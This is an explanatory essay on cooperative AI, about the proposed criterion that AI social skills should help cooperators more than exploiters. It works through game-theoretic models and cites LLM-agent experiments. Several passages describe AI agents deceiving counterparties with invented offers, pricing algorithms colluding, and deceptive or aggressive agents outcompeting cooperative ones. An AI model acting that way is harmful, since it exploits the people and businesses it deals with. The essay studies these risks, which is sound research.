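# Asymmetric benefit: choosing AI cooperative capabilities that help cooperators more than exploiters

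## What the criterion asks and where it comes from

Asymmetric benefit is a proposed test for deciding which social skills AI developers and research funders should advance. A skill passes if it gives more help to agents that want to cooperate than to agents that want to exploit them. The test comes from cooperative AI, a research field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. It addresses the worry that many skills that help an agent cooperate also help it exploit others.

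A developer who trains an AI to negotiate better may well make it better at both cooperating and exploiting. Suppose a bakery sends an AI agent to buy flour from a mill. The agent works out that the mill cares most about steady orders, which the bakery can promise at no loss because it bakes the same amount every week. So the agent offers a year's contract in return for a lower price, and both businesses do better than they would from a single sale. But the same skill at reading the other side might let the agent notice that the mill has to empty a silo by Friday. It could then invent a rival offer, stall until Thursday evening, and get the flour at a price that barely covers the mill's costs.

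Negotiating is a cooperative capability, a skill that helps agents find, agree on or keep to mutually beneficial outcomes. It is also dual-use, meaning it can be used to harm or exploit others too. A cooperator is an agent that tends to seek outcomes that leave all parties to an interaction better off, even when it could gain by taking from them. An exploiter tends to seek gains at its partners' expense through defection, deception or threats. Outsiders are people or agents who take no part in an interaction but are affected by it, such as a second bakery that finds the mill has already promised its whole output.

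The bakery's agent has the same capability in both versions of the story but a different propensity. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for grant proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the field, defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Some research goals in the field concern propensity. For instance, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes building agents that help strangers, return help and take an intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals. An agent could have all these traits and still be bad at negotiating. Asymmetric benefit is a property of capabilities, and it matters because the people who develop a capability often cannot choose the goals of everyone who ends up with it.

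### The prisoner's dilemma

The bakery and the mill both want a deal but disagree about the price. Their interaction is mixed-motive, meaning their interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The best-known model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher ran an early experiment with it in 1950, in which they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

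In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. Five is the temptation (T), which a player earns by defecting against a cooperator. Three is the reward for mutual cooperation (R), one is the punishment for mutual defection (P), and zero is the "sucker" payoff (S), which a player gets by cooperating when the other defects. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in his computer tournaments, where programs played the game over 200 rounds, according to *iterated prisoners dilemma axelrod*, a reconstruction of the tournament in code.

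A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. This holds whenever T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

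If a player switches from mutual cooperation to defection, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, so the pair's total falls from 6 to 5. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more points. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to one-sided exploitation is not, because the victim drops from 1 to 0. But once the players are at 5 and 0, no Pareto improvement is available, because any change would leave the exploiter with less. An outcome can therefore be efficient in the economist's sense even if one player reached it by exploiting the other, so it matters where the parties started.

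The game leaves out much of what happened at the mill. It has only one way to cooperate, so the players have nothing to bargain over, and they move simultaneously in a single round, so they can't make threats. But it does isolate the choice that separates a cooperator from an exploiter.

### Two earlier ideas

Differential technology development means trying to advance beneficial or protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it as a response to existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Wen (2024), in *differential technology development*, quotes his 2019 advice to slow down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up those that reduce it. Bostrom also held that it matters who develops a technology, when, and in what context.

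Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, reworked the idea for governments and research funders. Their model case is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from the technologies they replace. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary they posted online, they distinguish four kinds of technology:

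- risk-increasing technologies, which cause harm or could cause a catastrophe;
- safety technologies, which modify a risky technology to make it less harmful;
- defensive technologies, which reduce the risk while leaving the risky technology as it is;
- substitutes, which bring similar benefits at less risk.

The strategy works only where somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, and offer the strategy as one consideration among several in governing technology.

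Negotiating skill fits this scheme badly. Skill at seeing through a bluff protects the mill's agent, but it also helps the bakery's exploitative agent pick out which of the mill's warnings are empty. Differential technology development compares one technology with another, while asymmetric benefit compares how much two users gain from the same skill. If the cooperator reliably gains more, the skill becomes a candidate for early development under the broader strategy. Sandbrink and colleagues allowed for this sort of extension when they considered the name "differential progress" and saw merit in counting methods, techniques and principles of institutional design as technologies.

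The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a March 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex about whether it is worth reasoning with political opponents. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it helps the good side more than the bad. Under good conditions, people who are right can produce better evidence and arguments than people who are wrong. He called violence symmetric, because a punch lands just as hard whoever throws it, and he put rhetoric and documentaries in the same class. Health officials can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can also make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. A side that relies on symmetric weapons wins only by luck, about half the time.

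Alexander also considered the objection that the good side might win fights because more people join it. He answered that the larger army comes from earlier persuasion, so the credit belongs to the arguments that recruited it. If anything, he thought, violence favors whoever is more ruthless. Similarly, among AI agents, cooperators may do well with a skill merely because there are more of them, and some skills may help exploiters more. But Alexander's weapons are supposed to favor whoever is right, which is different from favoring cooperators, since a cooperator can be badly mistaken about facts that an exploiter gets right. He also claimed that debate favors truth only where the participants are charitable and intelligent, and admitted that these conditions might never hold in practice.

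### The 2020 research agenda

The question about AI skills in particular comes from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda by researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. Allan Dafoe, its first author, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on differential technology development. The agenda criticized AI researchers for giving too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are rare. If each of two players has two options and ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet around 10 to 15 percent of machine learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

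Dafoe and colleagues take agents' basic preferences as given. They leave the task of making an AI system want what its human principal wants to alignment research, and assign to cooperative AI the question of what agents with given preferences can do together. They sort the relevant capabilities into four groups and use small games to show what each contributes.

*Understanding* covers predicting what other agents will do and knowing what they believe and want. For example, suppose two researchers want to work together. One prefers a particular problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they collaborate. If the flexible researcher does not know the other's preference, they may end up working on different problems, which leaves both worse off.

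Players need *communication* when knowing the payoffs is not enough to decide what to do. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 1 each, a hunter who goes after a hare earns 0, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to follow through. Talk works less well in chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, because each driver has a motive to pretend not to have heard the other.

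*Commitment* means making promises or threats that others can believe. More information doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players already know everything about the game and still prefer to defect. But suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. With the payoffs above, the other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise to cooperate would fail, because the other player could still get 5 by defecting.

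*Institutions* are the rules, norms and conventions that shape the game. They can link rounds, so that a player who defects in one round loses cooperation in later ones, or they can change the payoffs. In the game above, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did.

The same authors describe three ways in which progress on these capabilities could do harm. One is that cooperation can hurt the people it leaves out. Criminals benefit from reputation systems on the darkweb, bidders collude in auctions, and pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement between the firms that run them. This is a problem for asymmetric benefit as well as for cooperative AI in general, because a skill can favor cooperators over exploiters by a wide margin and still harm outsiders. For example, two mills that fix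 the price of flour may cooperate very well with each other while leaving every bakery in town worse off.

Another harm is that research on cooperation may, as a by-product, improve coercion (getting something from another by threats or force). Each group of capabilities has a coercive use. Understanding a partner includes understanding its weaknesses. To communicate where interests conflict, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest, which is also what a liar needs to do. A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, and insight into institutions can be used to promote obedience. Asymmetric benefit is meant to screen for this harm.

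Cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. People keep contracts partly because a court can punish them for breach, and competition between groups has plausibly driven much of the growth of cooperation within them. It may therefore be hard to train cooperative skills without also training coercive and competitive ones. A screen that excluded every capability useful for threats would also exclude the ability to punish defectors, and some cooperation would be lost as a result.

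Dafoe and colleagues asked whether researchers can identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for Pareto-improving cooperation as opposed to coercion. They had already given reasons to expect that broad gains in cooperative competence do more good than harm overall. This question is narrower because it requires distinguishing one capability from another. They tentatively offered a few candidates.

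Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, is one candidate. An agent can stop listening to a channel it finds unrewarding, so over time the channel should survive only where it benefits the listener. But this protects only an agent that can tell it is losing, and the mill in the opening example never learns that the rival offer was invented. Trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify an agent's observations, and norms against lying look like stronger candidates, because each helps honest disclosure more directly than deception. They are also mostly features of an agent's surroundings, so a funder could work on most of them without making any single agent more skilled.

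For commitment, the agenda contrasts multilateral devices, such as legal contracts that take effect only when every party consents, with unilateral ones. A blackmailer can commit to a threat on its own, but would struggle to get its victim to sign a contract enforcing it. The contrast is useful but incomplete. The conditional promise that solves the prisoner's dilemma is itself unilateral, so a rule against unilateral commitment would block that promise too. Two price-fixing mills could also sign a multilateral contract.

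The agenda gives no measurements to support any of these candidates and presents the matter as an open problem. GovAI's summary of the paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, credits it with the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a commitment of $15 million and has Dafoe among its trustees. One of the Foundation's funding aims is "differential progress", by which it means progress on capabilities that raise social welfare across many environments relative to progress on dual-use ones. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, is also meant to reward capabilities that promote cooperation among all players more than other capabilities. The original game was unsuitable because it has a single winner and no player can do better without another doing worse. The Foundation still invites proposals on how far beneficial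 cooperative capabilities can be developed differentially, if at all.

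## Four ways to define a benefit that favors cooperators

Anyone who takes up that invitation has to decide what it means for a skill to help cooperators more. There are at least four reasonable readings. On the gap reading, a skill qualifies if cooperators gain more from it than exploiters do. On the selection reading, it qualifies if it makes cooperators better able to survive and spread. On the welfare reading, it qualifies if it raises total welfare. On the use reading, it qualifies if it serves mutual gain more often than coercion. A skill can qualify on one reading and fail on another, so two people who disagree about a skill may only be using different readings.

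Three of the readings can be written as formulas. Suppose a share *p* of a population are cooperators and the rest are exploiters. Let C₀ and C₁ be a cooperator's average payoff before and after the skill arrives, and let E₀ and E₁ be the corresponding averages for an exploiter.

### The gap and selection readings

On the gap reading, a skill passes if

C₁ − C₀ > E₁ − E₀

This is the most literal version of the test, but it should also require that cooperators gain something (C₁ > C₀). Otherwise, a disaster that took 1 point from every cooperator and 2 from every exploiter would satisfy the inequality.

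The formula measures benefit in points, but one could use proportions instead. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) divides the average payoff of aggressive agents by that of cooperative agents, so a ratio below 1 means the cooperative agents earn more. By this measure, a skill favors cooperators if it lowers the ratio. The choice between points and proportions matters when one side starts with a higher payoff, because a gain of 1 point is a third of 3 but two-thirds of 1.5.

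The selection reading is about which agents people keep. Businesses will presumably drop AI agents that earn little and buy more of those that earn a lot. If agents multiply in proportion to their payoffs, the cooperators' share in the next generation is

p′ = pC / (pC + (1 − p)E)

and a skill passes if p′ is higher with it than without it. This happens whenever the skill raises C/E. Cooperators may still be dying out, only more slowly, so a stricter version also requires C₁ > E₁, which means that their share actually grows.

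In another standard model, replicator dynamics, the cooperators' share changes at the rate p(1 − p)(C − E). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, a 2025 paper, uses replicator dynamics to examine whether deceptive AI agents would outcompete cooperative ones in the long run. In this model the gap and selection readings agree at any given mix of agents, since both depend on whether the skill raises C − E. But payoffs change as the mix changes from one generation to the next, so a skill that favors cooperators today may not favor them after ten generations.

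One way to deal with this is to run the process to its end. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using a Moran process with populations of twelve agents. Every agent plays every other. One agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, is then copied over another chosen at random, and this repeats until all twelve are of the same kind. A kind with no advantage should take over about as often as its starting share, so one that starts with four of the twelve agents should take over about a third of the time. On this version of the selection reading, a skill passes if it makes cooperators more likely to take over.

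### The welfare reading and the Foundation's definition

On the welfare reading, a skill passes if it raises the average payoff of the whole population, W = pC + (1 − p)E:

W₁ > W₀

The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of differential progress is close to this reading. A skill counts if it raises social welfare "in a wide range of environments", and the Foundation wants such skills to advance faster than those that also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others. The definition does not mention cooperators or exploiters, so a skill could help exploiters most and still count if it raised social welfare in enough environments.

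Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made the case for this aim in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation online seminar on 10 March 2022. Clifton was then at the Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Martin was a PhD student at King's College London. They pointed out that skills that help an agent succeed among other agents can lower social welfare. They therefore argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They also argued that nobody can know whether such progress is happening without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and they presented early work on one.

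"Robustly" and "a wide range" both need a rule for combining results across environments. A skill might raise welfare slightly in 90 of 100 environments and cause a disaster in the other 10. It would pass if we counted the environments where welfare rose, but could easily fail if we averaged the change in welfare across all 100.

Cooperative capabilities are also hard to separate from dual-use ones. According to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others is dual-use. If so, most of these skills are both cooperative and dual-use, and the Foundation has to compare degrees of benefit and danger. The course concedes that it is not yet clear what differential development would look like in cooperative AI.

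*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines the range more exactly. It starts from AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For cooperative intelligence, it adds a wide range of co-players, since an agent that does well with one partner may do badly with another. It then restricts the test to settings where an agent does well if and only if it can take up opportunities for mutual gain, so the agent's own score is a fair guide to its cooperative skill. But this restriction also removes the settings where an agent can gain by exploiting others, which are where we would find out what an exploiter could do with the same skill.

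In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Allan Dafoe defended a welfare reading that requires no gap between what cooperators and exploiters gain. He accepted that raising cooperative skill generally would help antisocial actors as well as prosocial ones, but argued that the net effect would probably still be good. Someone who holds this view can support work on a skill without believing that it favors cooperators.

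### The use reading

The 2020 question about capabilities "disproportionately useful" for cooperation as opposed to coercion concerns what agents do with a skill. It has no obvious formula because it is unclear what to count. Suppose an agent uses its skill at drafting binding agreements for ninety-nine ordinary sales and one act of blackmail. The skill is overwhelmingly cooperative if we count uses, but the blackmail might involve more money than all the sales combined.

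Writers can easily shift from the welfare reading to the use reading. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Clifton and Martin for the goal of advancing skills that robustly improve social welfare, but takes its examples, such as reputation systems, from the 2020 agenda's list of aids to honest communication. Honesty and welfare often go together, but a reputation system that honestly tells criminals which of their suppliers are reliable makes everyone else worse off.

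### Two skills that split the readings

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose half the agents are cooperators, who always cooperate, half are exploiters, who always defect, and they meet at random. A cooperator gets 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 when it meets an exploiter, for an average of 1.5. An exploiter gets 5 when it meets a cooperator and 1 when it meets another exploiter, for an average of 3. The population average is 2.25.

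If cooperators could recognize exploiters perfectly, they would defect against exploiters and keep cooperating with each other. Alternatively, everyone could gain a skill we can call deal-finding, which adds 1 to the payoff for mutual cooperation and 2 to the temptation payoff, because bigger deals are worth more to both parties if they keep to them and even more to a party that cheats.

| | Cooperators | Exploiters | Average |
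|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither skill** | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Recognition** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Deal-finding** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Cooperators gain half a point from either skill, so we can't tell from their payoffs alone which skill favors them. Recognition easily passes on the gap reading, because exploiters lose 2 points. But it also cuts average welfare by a third. Half of all meetings are between a cooperator and an exploiter, and recognition lowers the pair's combined payoff from 5 points to 2, because the cooperator now defects too.

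By contrast, deal-finding raises average welfare by a third, but exploiters gain twice as much as cooperators, so it fails on the gap reading. On the selection reading, the result depends on the model. If agents multiply in proportion to their payoffs, the cooperators' share drops to a third in the next generation with or without the skill, because C/E stays at one half. Under replicator dynamics, their share falls faster with the skill, because they trail exploiters by 2 points instead of 1.5.

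Both welfare results are temporary if the population can change. With proportional copying, recognition works out as follows:

| Generation | Cooperators, no skill | Average welfare, no skill | Cooperators, recognition | Average welfare, recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 1.50 |
| **1** | 33% | 1.89 | 67% | 1.89 |
| **2** | 18% | 1.50 | 82% | 2.36 |

After one generation the two populations have the same average welfare, but it is rising in one and falling in the other. The average approaches 3 with recognition, as exploiters disappear, and 1 without it, as cooperators die out. Cooperators also die out with deal-finding, which leaves everyone with the payoff for mutual defection, a payoff that deal-finding does not raise.

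Recognition lowers average welfare for any fixed mix of cooperators and exploiters, so it is worthwhile only if the mix shifts enough to raise welfare later. That won't happen if the exploiters' owners are rich or stubborn enough to keep running them at a loss.

The result also depends on how we measure welfare. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives two common options, adding the agents' payoffs or multiplying their surpluses (what each gains over having no agreement). One-sided outcomes score low when we multiply. If we count each payoff as a surplus over zero, a meeting where the exploiter takes 5 and the cooperator gets nothing scores 0, while mutual defection scores 1. Averaged over all meetings, recognition then raises welfare from 2.5 to 3, so it passes under this measure even though it failed when we added payoffs.

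The use reading gives no clear answer for either skill. Cooperators use recognition to protect themselves, which is neither a deal nor a threat. On average, four meetings include one between two cooperators, two between a cooperator and an exploiter, and one between two exploiters. Agents therefore use deal-finding for mutual gain in one meeting and for exploitation in two. But if we count agents instead of meetings, two cooperators and two exploiters benefit from it. Strictly speaking, none of this is coercion, because the game has no threats.

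Experiments with language models have produced similar splits. Willis and colleagues told models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for repeated play of the same game, and in one condition had each model criticize and rewrite its strategies. With ChatGPT-4o, rewriting raised the average payoff of aggressive strategies by about 0.41 points a round and that of cooperative ones by about 0.32, if we weight the three kinds of opponent equally. Rewriting therefore narrowly fails on the gap reading and passes on the welfare reading. But in populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, it reduced aggressive takeovers from 66 to 49 percent of runs. Rewriting had helped cooperative strategies most against aggressive opponents, where their payoff rose from 1.55 to 2.53 a round, and most of the population was aggressive. In populations that started evenly split,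 takeovers rose from 14 to 19 percent, a difference that could easily be chance in 100 runs.

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the exercise with newer models and got a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both kinds of strategy again earned more after rewriting, but the aggressive ones gained about 1.06 points and the cooperative ones only 0.28. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, their takeovers rose from 12 to 59 percent. The technique therefore meets the welfare definition with both models, but from this same starting population it meets the selection definition only with the earlier model.

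### What a verdict has to specify

Whether a skill favors cooperators depends on who learns it. In the example above, everyone learned deal-finding. If only cooperators learn it, and exploiters can't cheat their way to a share of the bigger deals, cooperators rise to 2 while exploiters stay at 3, so the skill passes on the gap reading after all. If only a single agent learns a skill, it can profit while barely changing the averages. Dafoe and colleagues are optimistic only about "large and broadly distributed" increases in cooperative competence, so their view gives little reason for optimism about a skill that one company keeps for itself.

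A verdict should also state how skilled agents are to begin with. Suppose cooperators spot exploiters with probability *q* and never mistake a cooperator for an exploiter. Then C = 1.5 + 0.5q and E = 3 − 2q, so cooperators do better than exploiters when q is above 0.6. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 slows the cooperators' decline, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses it. A researcher who tested only the first improvement might conclude that better recognition cannot reverse the decline.

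The mix of agents can matter as much as the skill. Deal-finding leaves C/E unchanged only because cooperators are half the population. It raises the ratio slightly when they are a minority and lowers it when they are a majority. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) argued that social intelligence is relative and has no defined value until one specifies the other agents and the range of environments. Later experiments partly allow for this by testing more than one mix. *Not a Monolith* (2026), a study of models from four Chinese labs, starts some populations with equal numbers of each kind and others with an aggressive majority. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites assessments of whether a capability helps cooperation either in general or in specific settings, and a verdict for one setting is much easier to defend.

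None of the formulas so far includes outsiders. Deal-finding adds 0.75 points per agent to average welfare, but if those points come from customers who now pay higher prices, total welfare has not risen. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed that factory farming was a good example of how cooperation can harm those it excludes. People have become much better at cooperating, and some of the gains have come from harming pigs and cows, which can't negotiate. A developer can't rule out harmful cooperation by definition, because according to the Foundation's course, there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so somebody has to decide whose losses count.

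Finally, "exploiter" can refer to a disposition or an act, and here it refers to a disposition. Once cooperators can recognize exploiters, the exploiters have nobody to exploit, yet the share of moves that are defections rises from 50 to 75 percent. Someone who counted acts would wrongly conclude that recognition had spread exploitation.

A strategy labeled "aggressive" can also be less exploitative than its label suggests. After rewriting, Claude's "aggressive" strategies cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than its "cooperative" ones, compared with 56 points before. A population of only the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round, compared with 1 for the originals. They were still labeled aggressive because of the instructions the model had received, but much of the effect of rewriting was to make them exploit less.

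## The theoretical argument that cooperative skill favors cooperators

In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues proposed the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which says that if many agents become much better at cooperating, the world will usually be better off on balance. They gave three arguments. First, cooperation directly benefits those who take part. Second, when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, whereas gains from cooperation add up. Third, in evolution and history, large cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller groups that lived off others or fought them.

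This is a claim about welfare, so it could be true even if exploiters gained more than cooperators from every skill. Each argument needs a further premise to establish asymmetric benefit.

### Who gains directly

The first argument follows almost directly from the agenda's definition of cooperation. Cooperating means improving the participants' joint welfare, so better cooperation has to benefit the participants, and any harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues think the direct gains will often outweigh this harm if the skill is widely spread, because fewer agents are then left out. For example, if two bakeries out of ten learn to buy flour together, the other eight may pay more. If all ten learn, no bakery is left out, although their customers may still lose. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the balance depends on the social context and leave it as an open question.

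In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared cooperative skill to trade. Two countries that start trading may take business from a third, but the third can look for a new role in the world economy, and nearly everyone benefits eventually. The comparison works only if those left out still have something to offer and someone to offer it to. Dafoe worried that AI systems might one day cooperate so much better with each other than with humans that humans get left behind as trading partners.

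The direct gains also go to anyone who takes part in a good deal, including exploiters. An exploiter will sign a profitable contract and keep to it when cheating would benefit them less. So this argument shows that cooperating is beneficial, but not that cooperators gain more from cooperative skill than exploiters do.

### Whether coercive gains cancel

If two chess players improve equally, neither wins more often against the other than before. Dafoe and colleagues expect something similar when everyone becomes better at coercion. Cooperative skill also benefits others, so if a bakery's agent gets better at finding good deals, the mill it buys from gains too. It is therefore in each agent's interest to help the others learn.

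Suppose each agent we train adds 1 point of surplus for both sides of a deal. A trained agent can also pressure an untrained partner into handing over 3 points, but when both agents are trained, their pressure cancels out.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither trained** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A trained** | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| **Both trained** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Training both agents leaves both better off, as the hypothesis predicts. Training only A also raises their total welfare, but it makes B worse off. The hypothesis therefore covers only broadly distributed skill.

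Skill can spread by itself and still leave both agents worse off. In this example, training always improves an agent's own position by 4 points, from 0 to 4 if the other is untrained and from −2 to 2 if the other is trained. If training also takes 3 points from each agent that trains, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both will still train, and each will end up with −1 point, when they would have had 0 if neither had trained.

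Even with free training and perfect cancelling, A and B gain the same amount. If A is an exploiter and B is a cooperator, the result is a tie. For cooperators to come out ahead, more of the new surplus has to go to them. Suppose it arises only when two cooperators meet, and gives them 2 points each. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in the population, and let *t* be the amount a trained exploiter can still take from a trained cooperator. Then the average gains from training everyone are

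cooperators: 2p − (1 − p)t

exploiters: pt

Cooperators gain more than exploiters if *t* < 2*p*. Average welfare rises by 2*p*² whatever *t* is, because transfers only move points between agents. For example, if half the agents are cooperators (*p* = 0.5) and *t* is 1.5, cooperators gain 0.25 points on average and exploiters gain 0.75. The hypothesis holds in this population, even though exploiters gain three times as much as cooperators.

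The chess comparison suggests that *t* should be close to zero, but chess players both attack and defend. A cooperator that won't deceive or threaten anyone uses its training only to defend itself. Equal training therefore brings *t* to zero only if it improves defense as much as attack.

Some coercive skills also do damage when both sides have them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course covers the "commitment race", in which each agent tries to bind itself to a position before the other does. Suppose the bakery and the mill have 100 points to divide. If only the mill can bind itself, it can demand 70, and the bakery will accept 30 rather than get nothing. If both can bind themselves, and each commits to demanding 70 before hearing from the other, they reach no deal and both get nothing.

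### Contests in which equal skill is wasteful

Dafoe and colleagues say the cancelling argument works best when coercion destroys nothing and merely moves wealth from one agent to another. But agents can waste a lot of resources fighting over who gets the wealth. The standard model of this is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two players compete for a prize worth V. One spends *x* and the other spends *y*, neither gets its money back, and the first player wins with probability

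xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent *r* is the contest's decisiveness, or how much it helps to outspend a rival. A player who spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three if *r* is 1 and four times in five if *r* is 2.

The first player's expected payoff is V times this probability, minus *x*. To find the best *x*, we differentiate and set the result to zero:

rVxʳ⁻¹yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)² = 1

The players are identical, so we can look for a solution with x = y. The equation then reduces to rV/(4x) = 1, so each player spends rV/4 and together they spend rV/2. That is half the prize if *r* is 1 and all of it if *r* is 2. Each player still wins half the time, so the extra spending gets them nothing.

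With a prize of 8 points, each player expects to make 2 points if *r* is 1 and nothing if *r* is 2. A skill that raised *r* from 1 to 2 would therefore lower each player's expected payoff by 2 points. Each gained the same amount from joint training in the earlier example, so training that had both effects would benefit nobody.

Not every skill raises *r*. If training makes each unit of spending three times as effective for both players, the threes cancel in the formula and nothing changes, as in the chess comparison. But suppose the bakery and the mill take a dispute to an arbitrator. The ruling is largely luck when both have poor advocates. Better advocates on both sides can raise *r* by making an extra day of preparation matter more, so both sides prepare for longer. Skill at predicting the ruling might instead lead them to settle on the first morning and spend almost nothing.

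The formula stops working when *r* is above 2. When *r* is 3, it predicts that the players together spend one and a half times the prize, but either would do better by spending nothing. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that expected total spending in equilibrium never exceeds the prize, however decisive the contest is. It also discusses an earlier laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt with an $8 prize. When *r* was 1, the players together spent 56 percent of the prize on average, compared with a predicted 50 percent. When *r* was 3, they spent 84 percent, and the average profit per player fell from $1.76 to $0.66.

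It is unclear whether AI agents would do the same. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, found no study that made this comparison for Tullock contests. In other games, models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people. These tendencies would have opposite effects on spending in a Tullock contest, since cooperative players would agree to spend little, while players at the equilibrium would together spend the full value of the prize when *r* is 2.

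The model also assumes that the spending benefits nobody. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) considers research contests in which some of what each firm learns also helps its rival. Part of the spending is useful there, so a more decisive contest may be less wasteful than the basic model implies.

### Deterrence

Dafoe and colleagues argue that even skills for destroying things tend to cancel, through deterrence. The cancelling argument looks weakest for these skills, since two agents who can each burn down the other's warehouse are both more vulnerable than before. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, which they credit to leaders becoming much less aggressive toward other nuclear powers.

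They may be right about the leaders, but the record is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, we would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one. An average over many possible histories would include the ones where deterrence failed, and those might outweigh all the wars it prevented.

Deterrence can also be expensive when it works. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) distinguishes the cost of arming from the cost of the destruction if the parties fight. Deterrence avoids only the second cost, so two well-armed rivals that never fight are still worse off than two unarmed ones. The paper also finds conditions under which the parties choose to fight even though they could bargain, because settling under the threat of conflict is itself costly.

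*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models armed rivals that seize and defend resources with no authority above them. In the model, they can coexist only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. If better skills make fighting more decisive, they could therefore upset a balance that held when everyone was less capable.

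Deterrence faces a further problem with AI agents, because it requires a victim who knows what happened and who did it. States usually know when they have been bombed, but the mill that lowers its price because of an invented rival offer does not know it was deceived, so it cannot retaliate. Deterrence also requires a believable threat, so cooperators would have to learn some coercive skills themselves and be willing to use them.

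### The historical argument

The third argument is empirical. Single cells joined into multicellular organisms, individuals into colonies, tribes into cities, and cities into states. Dafoe and colleagues read this pattern as evidence that better cooperative skills favor larger and more inclusive groups over small parasitic ones.

One problem is selection bias, since we know most about the groups that lasted. If tribes formed a hundred larger unions and ninety-five collapsed within a generation, historians would have far more to say about the five that survived. To find out whether large-scale cooperation tends to succeed, we would need to count the failed attempts too.

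Groups can also win without making their members better off. Dafoe said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the median person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Farming still spread, and he attributed such patterns to military and economic competition, in which a group that adopts a more effective way of life forces its rivals to copy it or lose their resources. Such competition selects for whatever helps groups win, which only sometimes includes their members' welfare.

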